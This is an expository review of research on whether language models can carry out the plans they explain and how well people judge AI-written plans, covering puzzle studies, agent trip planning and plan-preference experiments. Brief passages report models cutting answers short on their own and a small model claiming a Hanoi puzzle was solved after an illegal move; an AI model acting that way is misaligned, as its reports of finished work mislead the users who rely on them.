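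That conclusion goes too far. Each rate comes from 27 answers, and the two rates became equal partly because GPT-5-mini identified the right principle less often, in 7 answers instead of 10, while correct executions rose from 5 to 7. The seven answers that identified the principle also weren't necessarily the seven that were executed correctly. Singh still reports a gap of 14.8%, or four answers, in this condition. This probably means that four of the seven answers with the right principle failed to apply it, while four others got the execution right without stating the principle. The judge's reliability on the labels behind the gap is also uncertain. A human scorer agreed exactly with the judge, GPT-5.2, on 176 of 180 answers, but that figure is for overall scores out of ten, and Singh gives no separate figure for the labels.

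### Following a known procedure for hundreds of steps

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a convenient test of execution over many steps because the plan is easy to state. A player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

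Shojaee and colleagues gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Claude was almost perfect with five disks and began to fail at about eight. With more disks, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They concluded that reasoning models have a limited ability to follow logical steps.

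Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each Hanoi move takes about ten, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out puzzles with more than 12 or 13 disks. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed on much smaller puzzles. He suggests that they deliberately cut their answers short, and cites one output that ended the list "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but a full solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. And with ten disks, Claude often made its first error at around move 100, which looks more like a mistake than a decision to stop.

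Lawsen's other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, is correct. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most one less than twice the boat's capacity. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues also tested six or more pairs with this boat and counted the models' answers to these unsolvable puzzles as failures. The objection does not affect their other River Crossing results. Claude also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

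A simpler explanation for much of the Hanoi result is that a small, constant error rate per move can look like a sudden loss of ability as the number of moves grows. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on only the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and gave them a rule that identifies the disk to move at each turn. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched what small random errors would produce as they add up. The arithmetic is the same as for the twenty-step plans discussed earlier. A model that gets each move right 99.7% of the time would solve the puzzle with five disks in 91% of attempts, with eight in 46% and with ten in 5%.

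If this is the explanation, the collapse is less worrying for someone planning a trip, since the same model would complete twenty equally easy steps 94% of the time. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. If the error rate per move were constant, the number of disks shouldn't affect how soon the first error comes.

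A reader may also not notice when the errors begin. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, includes a seven-disk puzzle that a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved correctly up to move 22. The next move was illegal, but the list continued in the same format and ended at move 63 with the claim that all the disks had reached the right peg. Nothing in the wording indicated an error, but a reader who knew that the puzzle takes at least 127 moves could reject the answer without checking individual moves.

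Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. He takes this as evidence that their reasoning was intact and that the original test mostly measured whether they could type out the moves. But a program is another way of stating the procedure, so the result also fits the view that models can state procedures they can't carry out by themselves. The result is weak evidence of planning too, because textbooks contain the same program and a model could have memorised it.

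Whether a model can carry out a solution it explains depends partly on whether it can run code. An agent that can run code could reliably solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, while the same model in a plain chat window could not write out the 32,767 moves. The model's explanation would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show users whether the model can carry out the solution. Tools help less with planning a trip to Japan, because no short program can produce the answer.

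### Is the gap built into language models?

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. It replied that 9.11 is larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. GPT-4o made the same mistake. When asked how to compare decimals, though, both models correctly described lining up the decimal points and comparing the digits from left to right. Zhang argues that better training won't close this gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out.

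Zhang attributes this to three features of how language models work. A model represents a symbol as roughly an average over all the contexts where it has appeared, so its representation of "9.11" also reflects dates and software versions. The parts of the network that produce new values can only approximate exact operations. Training to predict the next word leads the model to learn a description of a procedure and an instance of it as two separate patterns, and nothing makes one guide the other. He concludes that such models cannot execute procedures reliably and that scale, data and prompting will not fix this.

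In his own example, however, Claude Sonnet 4 worked through this same pair of numbers while explaining how to compare decimals, and concluded correctly that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. It could carry out the procedure when it wrote out the steps, but failed when it answered directly. This suggests that it failed to start the procedure, which is a much smaller problem than being unable to perform it.

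Zhang also cites a proof by Li and colleagues that writing out intermediate steps increases what this type of network can compute in principle. With T added steps, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can solve. Zhang regards such steps as a workaround for the limitation rather than a fix. This distinction may matter to someone designing a new kind of network, but a user who wants a correct answer has no reason to care. Reasoning models routinely write out such steps, and Zhang expects them to face similar limits but leaves the tests to future work.

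The experiments above suggest how those tests might turn out. Schmied and colleagues trained small Gemma2 models on the models' own reasoning, rewarding reasoning that led to higher payoffs, and the models explored more and earned more. When they instead trained a model on examples of UCB play, it performed about as well as UCB. The type of network stayed the same, so in this game the gap came largely from training. Singh's results also suggest this, since the reasoning model carried out correct analyses at least some of the time.

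However, the problem persists in newer models. When Mancoridis and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, it did no better than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 at producing examples of concepts, and it did worse at editing. In Singh's study, GPT-5-mini scored 4.22 out of 10 on a question about identifying costs from market data, while the older GPT-4.1-mini scored 8.61. According to Singh, GPT-5-mini ran the correct diagnostic but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Zhang's claim seems too strong as a law about language models, but he describes a real failure that training has reduced unevenly.

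### Success with a wrong explanation

In the tests described so far, models explained better than they performed. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) also found the reverse. Chacón Sartori had models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, try to improve a system over ten rounds. In each round the model read some measurements, stated what was limiting the system, chose a change and saw the result. He counted an action as successful if performance improved, and an explanation as correct if the measurement it named changed as predicted.

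One task was to make short programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler translates them into machine instructions. Claude's changes worked 72% of the time, but its explanations held up only 41% of the time. For one program, it proposed a change meant to reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran at most about 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed, so something else must have caused the improvement.

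The pattern reversed in the other task, which was to tune the settings for training a small image-recognition network. Explanations were correct 90% of the time, while actions succeeded 60% of the time. In one round, Claude correctly identified which setting had made training unstable, but its fix failed and the network's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference comes from what the model can observe. Training a network produces direct measurements of what is going wrong, so diagnosis is easy, but choosing a remedy is still hard. A processor's counters give little information about why a program is slow, so the model relies on rules of thumb that often work for reasons it can't observe. This is plausible, but the model also had fewer possible changes to choose from for the compiler (12) than for the network (24), and decades of writing about compilers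 may have given it better rules of thumb.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the exact rates. A measurement can change for reasons unrelated to the explanation, and a correct explanation can involve something that no counter records. In a side experiment, Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, and the average success rate of its actions was 20% when it saw ten rounds and 33% when it saw five. Both are far below 72%, so the rates seem to depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

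In these cases, a model can do a task but explains it poorly, much as some people can ride a bicycle but can't draw one. A user who rejects a travel plan because the model gives a poor reason for its route may be rejecting a good plan. For a single plan, checking the steps is more informative than judging the model's reasons, whether those reasons are good or poor.

### How much an explanation tells a user

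The studies disagree about which is better, the explanation or the performance.

| Study and task | Model | Correct explanation | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancoridis and colleagues: define a concept, then produce an example | Seven models, 2024–25 | 94% | 60% (after a correct definition) |
| Schmied and colleagues: calculate scores, then press a button | Gemma2 27B | 87% | 21% |
| Singh: identify a market principle, then apply it | GPT-4.1-mini | 30% | 0% |
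| Same task | GPT-5-mini | 37% | 19% |
| Chacón Sartori: speed up a program | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 72% |
| Chacón Sartori: tune a network | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 60% |

The averages in the table don't show whether a model succeeds more often when its explanation is good than when it is bad, which is what matters here, as it did for the hundred trip-planning agents earlier. Singh's results allow a rough estimate if his separate figure for the gap counts answers that identified the right principle but failed to apply it. That reading fits the numbers for both models in every condition. It would mean that GPT-5-mini executed correctly in 8 of the 36 answers with the right principle (22%) and in 12 of the 99 without it (12%). A correct explanation would then nearly double the chance of success, but failure would still be much more likely. With so few answers, the difference could be due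 to chance.

Longer reasoning may make a model more consistent without making it more successful. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples of concepts and later judge whether those examples were correct. On a scale where 1 is as inconsistent as guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 misused many concepts it had defined correctly. In Chacón Sartori's study, mismatches between explanation and outcome fell from 50% to 20% with extended reasoning, but the programs didn't run any faster. Users may therefore find fewer contradictions in a newer model's answer even when its plan is no better.

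All these models are at least several months old, and companies have released stronger ones since, so current models would probably succeed more often than the table shows. Their explanations may still be no better as evidence of ability, because newer models may also give more convincing explanations of tasks they can't do.

How much users should rely on an explanation also depends on the task. When a model writes out every step of a short calculation, the explanation contains most of the calculation, so a user who checks it has also checked the result. For a long procedure, a correct description is almost no evidence that the model will carry out hundreds of steps without an error, unless it can use a program to run them. When the causes are hidden, as they are inside a processor, the model's past results are better evidence than the reasons it gives.

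A traveller in Japan can check the order of the cities in the assistant's plan, but can't yet see whether the assistant will book the right night. A small trial helps if it resembles the job. Mancoridis and colleagues found that requiring a few correct classifications as well as a correct definition made only a modest difference to how well models did on further questions. The traveller is therefore likely to learn less from asking the assistant more questions about hotels than from having it make one refundable booking and checking the date on the confirmation.

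## Experiments in which people accept or reject a model's plan

A traveller who can't test a booking assistant first has to accept or reject its plan from the text. In a few experiments, researchers have had people make this kind of decision about plans that the researchers knew were good or bad. Participants in one experiment caught most of the invalid plans, but those in another trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones.

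### Judging plans for a robot

Chen and colleagues gave 30 people plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms and can carry two at once. One problem has four balls in four rooms, and GPT-4o's plan for it takes ten steps. Participants could see where everything started and where the balls had to end up, so they had all the information they needed on screen to check a plan. They earned a bonus for accepting valid plans and rejecting invalid ones.

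Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. One planner was Fast Downward, a classical program that searches through possible states and always gave a valid plan. The other three used GPT-4o, now an old model, and half of their plans were valid. Participants read each plan and rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7. What happened next depended on the planner:

- With the classical planner and with GPT-4o alone, participants accepted or rejected the plan and then learned whether it was correct.
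- With GPT-4o plus explanation, they learned whether the plan was correct, and why, before they accepted or rejected it.
- With GPT-4o plus refinement, they picked one of two lines in the plan, GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line on, and they accepted or rejected the new version.

Finally, they rated their trust again.

| Planner | Valid plans | Correct judgements out of 2 | Trust before | Trust after |
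|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | All | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o alone | Half | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | Half | 1.76 | No significant difference from GPT-4o alone | No significant difference from GPT-4o alone |
| GPT-4o with refinement | Half | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that correctness matters most, both for trust and for how well people judge plans. The result for trust is clear, since participants trusted the classical planner significantly more both before and after feedback. However, even the "before" ratings partly reflect feedback, because participants rated the second plan after learning whether the first was correct.

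The difference between 1.76 and 1.52 is weaker evidence. Someone who accepts every plan without reading it scores a perfect 2 with the classical planner but only 1 with GPT-4o, so a high score with the classical planner doesn't necessarily show good judgment. The difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

The 1.52 means that participants judged 76% of GPT-4o's plans correctly without help, when accepting every plan would have given 50%. So people can often tell whether a short plan is valid when they know all the rules and can see the starting position. They accepted about 88% of the classical planner's plans, all of which were valid. If they accepted GPT-4o's valid plans at the same rate, they must also have accepted about 36% of its invalid ones.

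### Did the explanations help?

The score rose significantly, from 1.52 to 1.76, when participants received explanations. This doesn't show that explanations help people judge plans, because each hand-written explanation included the correct verdict, which participants otherwise had to work out themselves. Participants who always followed the verdict would have scored 2, but they went against it in about one decision in eight.

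The difference is also small in absolute terms. Thirty whole-number scores cannot average 1.76, but 29 can, which suggests that the analysis left one person out. If so, participants made 44 correct judgements out of 58 without explanations and 51 out of 58 with them. The published figures are consistent with eight people judging one more plan correctly with explanations, one person judging one fewer, and the other twenty doing equally well either way.

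The reported statistics also contain an error. For this comparison, Chen and colleagues give a p-value of 0.020 and a test statistic (Z) of −4.59, but that Z would mean a p-value of about 0.000004. In the pattern just described, Z is about −2.3, which matches 0.020, so the p-value is probably right and the Z value wrong. Their other comparisons have the same mismatch. The effect sizes can't be right either, because they are calculated from the Z values. The reported effect size of −0.853 for explanations would be very large, but a more accurate figure is about half that.

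The trust ratings are a fairer test of what an explanation adds. Participants who used GPT-4o alone and those who also got an explanation all knew whether the plan was correct before they gave the second rating, so only the explanation differed. Trust didn't differ significantly, although an experiment with 30 people could miss a modest effect.

A model's own explanation may come with a wrong verdict. If GPT-4o had told participants that all its plans reached the goal, anyone who believed it would have accepted both plans and scored 1, below the 1.52 participants scored without help. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model's own explanations help people judge its plans.

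### Trust after a second attempt

Participants did worst, at 1.38, when GPT-4o had rewritten part of the plan, yet their final trust was higher than with GPT-4o alone (4.45 versus 3.85). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may expect a planner to correct itself when it revises, and so check the new version less carefully. If so, a traveller who asks the booking assistant to "try again from day three" might come to trust it more, even though the same model wrote both versions.

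However, neither difference was significant (p = 0.285 for the judgements), so the rise in trust is only a trend. Feedback also differed between the conditions. With GPT-4o alone, participants learned after every decision whether the plan had been correct, and half the time it hadn't. With refinement, they rated their trust without learning this, so their trust may have been higher only because they hadn't been told that any plan was wrong. To separate the effect of refinement from that of feedback, an experiment would have to give feedback in both conditions or in neither.

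### Everyday tasks with plausible plans

The plans that He and colleagues tested are closer to what people ask an assistant to do. Their 248 participants each worked through six tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning the week in Japan. GPT-3.5, an even older model than GPT-4o, wrote and carried out the plans. Only the plans for the first three tasks were flawed.

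The flaws were easy to overlook. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, but the agent could take only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. In the repair task, the plan ended with an extra step for notifying the user. The agent had no tool for that, so it submitted the repair request a second time.

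Two of the four groups, totaling 127 people, couldn't edit the plans, so they all judged the same text. Averaged over the tasks, 87% of them trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones. This gives an AUROC of 0.5 for telling correct plans from flawed ones, the same as guessing. In the robot experiment, the corresponding AUROC for GPT-4o's plans was 0.76.

He et al. infer that users calibrate their trust when a plan is good, because the plan's quality correlated strongly (0.72) with how well users' trust matched it. But their measure would produce this correlation even if users trusted every plan without reading it. The correlation between plan quality and trust itself was only 0.06.

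The measure also leaves out whether the plan worked when the agent carried it out. For the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the execution, trust can be compared with the outcome.

| Task | Expert rating of the plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
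| Alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

The experts marked the credit card plan down because it left out a step for looking up the full card number, but most runs succeeded anyway. So most people who trusted this plan were right about the outcome, but the study counted them as wrong. The plan for the trip to Japan, by contrast, was correct. It included a step in which users would choose between several routes, but in the automatic runs the agent chose a route itself, usually one that didn't match the request. The study counted people who trusted this plan as well calibrated, although almost all of their trips went wrong.

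Comparing trust with outcomes changes which participants were right, but they still don't appear to be better judges. Across the six tasks, the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%, while the share of participants who trusted a plan stayed between 79% and 94%. On average, 87% of participants trusted a plan and 54% of the runs succeeded.

The trip to Japan also shows why even a perfect judge of plans would make mistakes here. Across all four groups, the agent failed in about a third of the cases where it had a top-rated plan (235 of 717). Nearly half of these failures came from wrong details, such as the wrong route. In nearly all the others, the agent couldn't produce a valid action at some step. Both problems arise when the agent carries out the plan, so a reader can't see them in the plan.

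He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they were clear, well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. Some participants' comments support this. One liked the numbered steps because they left "less room for errors or misinformation". But all six plans had this structure, and nobody saw the same plan in a messier form. So although the study shows that people trusted plausible plans too much, it doesn't show how much of that trust came from the clear presentation, from a general willingness to believe the assistant, or from not reading closely.

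The flawed plans were also all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. This probably doesn't explain the result, because participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust the plan less. If anything, the risk should have made them more suspicious of the flawed plans.

### Giving users more control

Half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent used it, and half could supervise the execution by approving, commenting on or replacing each action. He et al. expected both kinds of involvement to make people more critical, and so better at deciding what to trust.

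Trust matched the experts' rating of the plan about 50% of the time in all four groups. People who could edit the plans were less confident in them, but no better at telling good plans from bad ones. The psychology experiments gave reason to expect this pattern.

Editing helped with one flawed plan but made several good ones worse. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. In the currency task, some of them split the two transactions, which raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But the average quality of the three correct plans and the flawed repair plan fell. In the alarm task, where the original plan was perfect, the agent succeeded in 89% to 95% of runs with the unedited plan and in 75% to 82% when people could edit it.

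Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where the success rate rose from about 5% to 23%. People could see which route the agent had chosen and compare it with the request. In the fully automatic group, where people only watched the run, about 60% of participants said they trusted the result of the Japan task when it was wrong.

Involvement also made the work more demanding. One participant found planning "really challenging" and mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine". Someone who accepts a plan for this reason may have no opinion about whether the assistant can plan.

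### Writing a plan with a suggestion at hand

Valmeekam and colleagues asked people to write a plan for a Blocksworld puzzle. Forty-nine people worked without help, and 48 received a plan from GPT-4, said whether they thought it was correct, and could use it or write their own.

The suggestions made no significant difference to how many people submitted a correct plan, how long they took or how demanding they found the task. They may still have helped. Most people can solve these puzzles anyway (39 of 50 did in a separate test), so there was little room for improvement, and an experiment with groups this size would usually fail to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Valmeekam and colleagues used suggestions from a weaker model in an earlier version of the experiment, where 18 of 22 people with a suggestion solved the puzzle (82%), compared with 17 of 23 without one (74%). That difference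 is too small to mean much in groups this small.

Three of the 48 people accepted an incorrect suggestion from GPT-4, and two of them submitted it as their own plan. Valmeekam and colleagues see a potential for automation bias, people's tendency to go along with an automated system even when it is wrong. But GPT-4 solved about a third of these puzzles, so if its suggestions were typical, about 32 of the 48 were wrong and people accepted only about one in ten of those.

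This figure is far below the estimated 36% for the robot plans and the 87% for the everyday tasks. One likely reason is that participants knew they would have to submit their own plan. In the earlier version they had also solved a practice puzzle first, and the setup here was similar. People seem to judge a procedure better when they have carried it out themselves, and these participants had just done something very close to it. They also had all the rules in front of them, whereas someone reading a plan for a currency exchange doesn't know how the agent will turn its steps into actions.

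The three studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. They used different models, and some invalid plans are easier to spot than others. It is also unclear how many correct suggestions people rejected. Someone who rejected every suggestion would never accept a bad one, but would be no better at telling good plans from bad than someone who accepted them all.

A traveller could still use the idea by sketching a rough route before reading the assistant's plan. If the group sleeps in Osaka the night before Nara in the sketch but in Tokyo in the assistant's plan, the traveller knows to check that night.

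### Explanations that tell the user something new

Some plans look wrong only because the user lacks information that the planner has. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) studied this with a simulated rescue robot that used conventional planning algorithms, not a language model. The user has a map of the building from before a disaster, while the robot has current information about corridors blocked by rubble and newly opened paths. The robot's best route may therefore look wasteful or impossible to the user.

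An explanation in this study is a set of corrections to the user's map. For a full explanation, the robot chooses corrections E that make its plan the cheapest one available on the corrected map:

cost of the robot's plan on (user's map + E) = lowest cost of any plan on (user's map + E)

The robot can meet this condition by listing every difference between the maps, or by giving the smallest set of corrections that is enough. It can also give only the corrections that affect the actions in its plan, which show that the plan will work but not always that it is the best one.

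In the main experiment, 27 people each saw 12 maps and had to say whether the robot's plan was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Most of those who asked for an explanation answered correctly. On five of the maps, the partial corrections showed only that the plan would work, and most people recognised this instead of treating the explanation as proof that the plan was the best.

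Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that explanations like these can convince people that a plan is correct as well as optimal. Their experiment supports the claim about optimality better than the claim about correctness. The researchers told participants that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan but never showed them one, so anyone who assumed that every plan would work was always right about that. The study shows that people can use true corrections to judge how good a plan is, but not that they would notice an invalid one.

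The robot's corrections were also bound to be true, because the program calculated them by comparing the two maps. A language model usually has no reliable record of what the user wrongly believes, and it can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. But a specific correction is easier to check than a verdict such as "the plan meets your goal." A reader told that a hotel's reception closes at 9 p.m. can look up the closing time and compare it with the train times.

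Users may not ask for facts like this on their own. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the most common type asked why the plan included a particular action. Most of the others asked why the planner hadn't chosen a different action or time. These participants already knew the rules of each scenario, so they had less need to ask about them. A traveller who asks similar questions could get a sensible reason for visiting Kyoto before Osaka without finding out that the hotel is full.

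### What an approval shows

People who use agents in their own work make similar decisions many times a day. Many agents ask for approval before they edit a file or make a purchase, and users can often switch to automatic approval. Companies can count how often users approve, reject or interrupt. Approval depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much effort it takes to check, as well as on how capable users think the agent is, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users think the agent is capable.

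Suppose a user believes that an action is right with probability p. A mistake would cost L, checking costs c, and checking would catch a mistake with probability d. Checking is then worth the effort only if

(1 − p) × d × L > c

For example, say a check takes one minute and always catches a mistake. If the user can undo a bad edit in five minutes, checking is worthwhile only when they are less than 80% sure that the edit is right. If a wrong hotel booking is as bad as losing 500 minutes, they should check unless they are at least 99.8% sure. A user who is 90% sure of each edit and booking would therefore approve every edit without checking and check every booking. How often they approve without checking would depend on what share of the agent's actions are bookings, even though they are equally confident in the agent throughout.

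The formula also explains why people might approve plans they can't judge. If reading the plan rarely exposes a mistake, d is close to zero and checking isn't worth a minute. This may have been true for many of the people who trusted both the flawed and the correct plans in the experiment by He and colleagues. Such a user might approve nearly every plan despite having serious doubts about the agent.

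Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. Of the 124 people who supervised the execution in that experiment, 114 stepped in to change at least one action, even though participants generally trusted the assistant. People may interrupt because the agent made a mistake, because they have changed their mind or because they want to add a detail. An experienced user might switch on automatic approval and also interrupt more often because they have learned which moments need attention, even if their opinion of the agent's ability hasn't changed.

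Experienced users may approve more often without knowing better what the agent can do. People who reported more experience with language models trusted the assistant more (a correlation of 0.38), but their trust matched the quality of the plans hardly any better (0.05). The trust of people with more experience of automatic assistants matched the results of the execution slightly less well (−0.20).

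To find out what users believe, a company would have to ask some of them, before the agent acts, how likely it is to succeed, and then record whether it succeeded. It would also help to record whether the user opened the plan, since an approval given two seconds after a ten-step plan appears is very weak evidence of what the user thought of it.

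## Plans people prefer compared with plans that work

People sometimes approve a plan just to get on with the job, so approval may be weak evidence of what they think of it. A choice between two plans should be more informative, because picking either one takes the same effort. Developers train and rank language models by asking people which of two answers is better, and they assume that the chosen answer is the more helpful one. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for plans in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. People chose the more helpful plan only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

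### Choosing a plan and then following one

The 126 participants worked on 300 questions. Half were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that required several facts, such as where the first tsar was born. For each question, one of four language models from 2024 wrote two plans that differed in strategy, detail or number of steps. The plans had about three steps on average and didn't reveal the answer. Each round went as follows:

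1. The participant reads the question and both plans, and picks the plan that seems more likely to help them answer quickly and correctly, or calls it a tie.
2. The software assigns one of the two plans at random, whatever the participant picked.
3. The participant follows that plan one step at a time, using a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia, for up to three minutes.
4. The software records whether the first answer was correct and how long it took.

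A third of the participants skipped the first step. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. It assigned plans at random, so people who were good at maths or especially keen on a plan couldn't choose which one to follow.

### Scoring how much a plan helps

Nobody could follow both plans for the same question, since they would already know the answer the second time. The two plans therefore had different users, and one group might be more skilled than the other. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing people who have answered different questions. Each person has a skill, and each combination of a question and a plan has a difficulty and a discriminability, which is how sharply success depends on skill. The chance of a correct answer is

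P(correct) = sigmoid(discriminability × (skill − difficulty))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

An example with invented numbers shows why raw averages can mislead. Plan A has a difficulty of 0, plan B has a difficulty of 1, and both have a discriminability of 1. Strong users have a skill of 2 and weak users a skill of −1. By chance, plan A goes to two strong and eight weak users, while plan B goes to eight strong and two weak ones.

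| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for a strong user | 88% | 73% |
| Chance of success for a weak user | 27% | 12% |
| Expected average across the ten users | 39% | 61% |

If more skilled people happen to use plan B, it can have the higher average score even though everyone would do better with plan A. Item response theory can avoid mistaking B for the better plan because it also uses each person's results on other questions to estimate their skill.

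The difficulty score also reflects speed. In the model, correct answers take longer when the difficulty is high and less time when the person's skill is high. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful. Balepur and colleagues reached the same conclusions with simple averages of accuracy and time, so the results don't depend on this model.

### How often people chose the more helpful plan

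Balepur and colleagues compared people's choices with other ways of predicting which plan would help more. They asked GPT-4o to choose between the plans, and built an agent on GPT-4o that followed each plan with similar tools. They also tested six reward models, which are programs that developers train to score answers, usually by how much people would like them. The table shows how often each method picked the plan that helped people more.

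| Method | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of most users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's choice | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Results of the GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, with a tie counted as half a correct choice. Balepur and colleagues report that most users preferred the less helpful plan in 129 pairs. Together with the percentages, this implies that most preferred the more helpful plan in 152 pairs and users were evenly split in 19. Excluding ties, the majority was right in 54% of pairs. With so few pairs, this could be luck, but the data rule out people being right much more than 60% of the time on this measure.

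The measure is noisy, though, because only about eight people followed each plan. Suppose one plan leads to the right answer 80% of the time and the other 70%. With eight attempts at each, the better plan would come out ahead only about 67% of the time, counting ties as half, so even a perfect judge of such plans would score about 67%. Speed adds some information, so the real limit may be higher, but 54% is still better than it first looks.

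Balepur and colleagues argue that the plans differed in how much they helped, because the better plan in each pair led to clearly better results than the worse one. But they used those same results to decide which plan was better. Even if both plans in every pair had a true success rate of 75%, sorting them this way would produce a gap of about 17 points. The agent's 62.7% in trivia is stronger evidence that the plans differed. It is unlikely to be luck, even as the highest of the 18 figures behind the table, so the helpfulness scores must contain some real information.

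Random assignment also makes it possible to test, without using the scores, whether people know what helps them personally. If they do, they should do better when assigned the plan they picked. They were about as accurate and as fast with plans they had rejected. This makes it less likely that the weak result reflects individual differences, where each person picks well for themselves but the majority's pick is a poor guide for everyone. It could still be that the two plans in many pairs were about equally helpful.

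### What made a plan attractive

Balepur and colleagues then tried to predict preferences from five simple features: the number of steps, words per step, words shared with the question, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. People preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. They also preferred plans that repeated words from the question in trivia, and plans with repetitive wording in maths, perhaps because repetition looks structured.

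Adjusted R² measures how well the features predict a variable. It is the share of the variable's variation that they account for, with a penalty for each feature. It can fall slightly below zero if the features are useless.

| What the features predict | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Which plan users prefer | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Which plan helps users | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Which plan models prefer | 0.37 | 0.58 |

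Surface features thus predict which plans people prefer better than they predict which plans help them. But they explain only about an eighth of the variation in people's preferences, so people were also responding to something else. One preference was partly justified, because plans with fewer and shorter steps did help people more in trivia. The features are much more strongly associated with the preferences of models (GPT-4o and the reward models together). In trivia, these models favoured plans with more steps, although such plans made both people and the agent do worse.

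Balepur and colleagues read all 129 pairs in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. In one, users had to find which country invented the sport played by a team called the Auckland Aces. Most people preferred a plan that used a single search. When one participant tried this, the search tool returned an irrelevant page called "Super Smash". The other plan used two smaller searches, and everybody who followed it got the right answer. Nothing in the text of the first plan was wrong, so a reader would have had to know how this search tool handles long queries to foresee the problem.

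Another question was about a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game. How many three-pointers did she average? The plan most people preferred starts with totals for all 15 games:

- Subtract 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers.
- Divide by 15 games to get 3.

The other plan divides first. The player scores 23 points per game, with 14 from free throws and two-pointers and the remaining 9 from 3 three-pointers. Both plans are valid, but only 30% of the people who followed the first one answered correctly, compared with 100% for the second. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose the first because adding up before dividing is familiar advice. The first plan involves larger numbers, which give people more chances to make mistakes, and this is easy to overlook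 when comparing the plans without doing the sums.

### Valid steps, wrong answers

The basketball plan was typical. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts at the least helpful plans, some by people and some by the agent. In most of them, the person or agent carried out a correct step badly. For example, one step in a maths plan was to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price of a bracelet, and the user counted six letters instead of seven.

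A valid plan is therefore useful only if it also suits whoever will carry it out, and people and agents don't always need the same thing. In 57% of the maths pairs and 63% of the trivia pairs, the plan that helped people more also helped the agent more. A traveller who makes all the bookings themselves, for example, may do best with a different itinerary from the one a booking assistant would handle best.

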